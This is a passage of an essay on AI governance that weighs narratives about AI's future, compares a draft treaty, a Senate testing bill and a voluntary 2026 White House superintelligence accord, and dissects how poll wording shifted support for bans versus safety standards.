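Even a precise treaty can be criticized for being drafted with too few alternatives in mind. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue in *The Stories We Govern By* that stories about AI's future can make one remedy look like the only one. They compared three manifestos: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's statement of the problem, Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and the research philosophy of DAIR, the institute that Timnit Gebru founded. They examined how each describes the future, society and technology, and how much choice each leaves to people.

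In Oldenburg and Papyshev's reading, all three treat the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy. Yudkowsky's institute expects extinction unless governments create a global "off switch" for the development of superintelligence. Andreessen expects abundance if governments keep out of the way. DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities organise and sometimes refuse to build it. Oldenburg and Papyshev would rather have governments record the harm that AI actually does, try out policies on a small scale and revise them. To show that this approach needn't be slow, they cite South Korea's response to Covid-19, in which officials introduced mass testing quickly and kept adjusting it.

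The charge of fatalism is only partly fair to the institute. A doctor who tells a patient that she will die without an operation isn't a fatalist, because he wants her to have the operation. But if he mentions only one of several possible operations, he narrows her choices, and a text that presents a halt and extinction as the only options does something similar.

The evidence that such texts have narrowed policy is thin. Oldenburg and Papyshev read only one document from each camp, and they acknowledge they don't know how these ideas reach policymakers. One of their examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They object that the order treats more computing as more danger. But the order required companies to report on such models, not to stop building them. The declaration is also a counterexample, since most of its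 33 principles don't mention superintelligence.

Their own approach depends on learning from failures. They point to American nuclear regulators, who tightened safety rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They concede that people who fear extinction expect no second chance after a loss of control, and they leave that dispute open. The break-in at Hugging Face somewhat supports their approach, because people noticed it and OpenAI could respond, but it doesn't show that the next failure will be as easy to survive.

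### What governments have adopted

Governments have mostly chosen testing and disclosure over bans. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must assess and reduce that risk, and can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In September 2025 California passed a law for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The largest developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, so part of the popular warning is already law in the state where many leading companies are based.

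One bill in Congress would go further. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would stop companies from deploying the most advanced systems until they had taken part in a federal testing programme. The federal government's main step in 2026 was much gentler. On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding".

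| | Draft treaty | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Governments, led by the US and China | Developers of advanced AI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| Which systems | Those trained with more than 10²² calculations | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ | The companies' own models |
| What threshold | No training above 10²⁴ | No deployment without federal testing | Standards inside each company |
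| How to check | Chip tracking and inspections | Government tests, with access to code and data | Internal teams, hired auditors and board committees |
| What happens on breach | Pressure, up to military force | At least $1 million a day | No legal penalty |

The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" and refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Two of the companies' leaders, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, called it only "a start". Zuckerberg said the idea was to give the public confidence that the technology works as intended (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026). David Sacks, by contrast, treated it as proof that the companies were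 "accepting responsibility".

The accord originally had no dates. The White House published some after the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

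These deadlines are clearer than most of the declaration. But a company could meet all the December ones by assigning some staff, signing a contract and publishing a plan, without changing any of its models. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and the companies choose the auditors. This is close to the "industry self-regulation" that the declaration's signatories opposed. They wanted independent overseers with the power to prohibit a system.

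In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from rules that kept out less qualified competitors, but the question is still a good one. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it, and the firm approved accounts that concealed enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The accord provides no similar body to inspect AI auditors.

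Voluntary promises can still be useful. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust require companies to work with the government and others. The task force has begun to apply some pressure. In October, it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A company that has publicly promised an audit will also find it harder to tell Congress that audits are impossible. The accord would look much stronger if the auditors published their findings and a company delayed a model because of them.

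### What voters choose when the question changes

Campaigners often respond to doubts about their demands by citing polls. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters in February 2026 and found that 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be developed safely, while 9% disagreed. In June the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on AI more powerful than today's, and 66% chose the standards and 21% chose the ban.

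The two groups asked different questions, which may help explain why support for a ban seems to have collapsed in four months. In February, people judged a prohibition without being offered another way to make AI safe, while those asked in June had to choose between a ban and another form of regulation. The June ban was also broader, because it covered systems more powerful than today's, including ones that fall far short of superintelligence.

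Other answers from June show how much the alternative matters. When the only other option was no regulation, the ban won by 63% to 17%. Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%. One hundred imaginary voters with fixed opinions can produce nearly the same results:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Ban | Standards | No rules |
| 45 | Standards | Ban | No rules |
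| 20 | Standards | No rules | Ban |
| 5 | No rules | Standards | Ban |
| 10 | Not sure | | |

Voters here prefer standards to a ban by 70 to 20, and a ban to no rules by 65 to 25. Support for the ban differs without anyone changing their mind, because the 45 voters in the second row support a ban when it is the only protection on offer but prefer standards when those are available. A campaigner could truthfully report that 65 voters would accept a ban, and an opponent could truthfully report that only 20 prefer a ban to standards.

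The AI Policy Institute found the same pattern with data centres. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI rules, 57% wanted to ban it, compared with 38% when the alternative came with safeguards, although the ban was worded identically. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. This is close to the demand that 69% supported in February, and the same sample preferred standards to a ban by three to one.

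The form of the question probably mattered too, because people tend to agree with statements that interviewers read to them, particularly reasonable-sounding ones. In the February poll, between 69% and 85% agreed with every principle tested this way, and the prohibition on superintelligence had the lowest support. The poll's headline result, 80% to 10%, came from a choice between two visions of the future. One combined human control with protection for children, privacy and accountable companies, while the other offered fast progress and few rules. Someone who cared only about children's safety would have picked the first, so the result isn't the "clear public mandate" for the whole programme that the Institute took it to be.

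The June poll is also biased, because it described the standards as measures to prevent AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. A voter who believed that description could expect the standards to provide the safety of a ban without giving up better AI. Supporters of a ban dispute that standards can keep superintelligence under control. Pollsters could learn more by telling people, before asking them to choose, that experts disagree about whether the standards would work and that a ban might delay new medicines. Both organisations favour regulation and used online panels, so neither poll settles how the public would react to a real bill and a campaign against it.

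The June results are more awkward for the White House than for the campaigners. Voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models over voluntary review (65% to 22%), and government-led standards over company-led ones (62% to 24%). The accord, which came three months later, is voluntary and leaves the standards to companies.

Democratic and Republican voters hardly differed. Mandatory standards had the support of 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans when the alternative was no regulation, and 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off-switch. Merve Hickok complained in The Philadelphia Inquirer that money for rival camps has polarised policymakers. Her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, signed the declaration alongside the Future of Life Institute, so people from different camps can still agree on principles. But agreement among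 voters doesn't settle whether policymakers are polarised, because policymakers also answer to donors and party leaders. A recorded vote in Congress on mandatory testing would test her claim better than any poll, because members would have to choose between a popular rule and the super PACs that oppose it.
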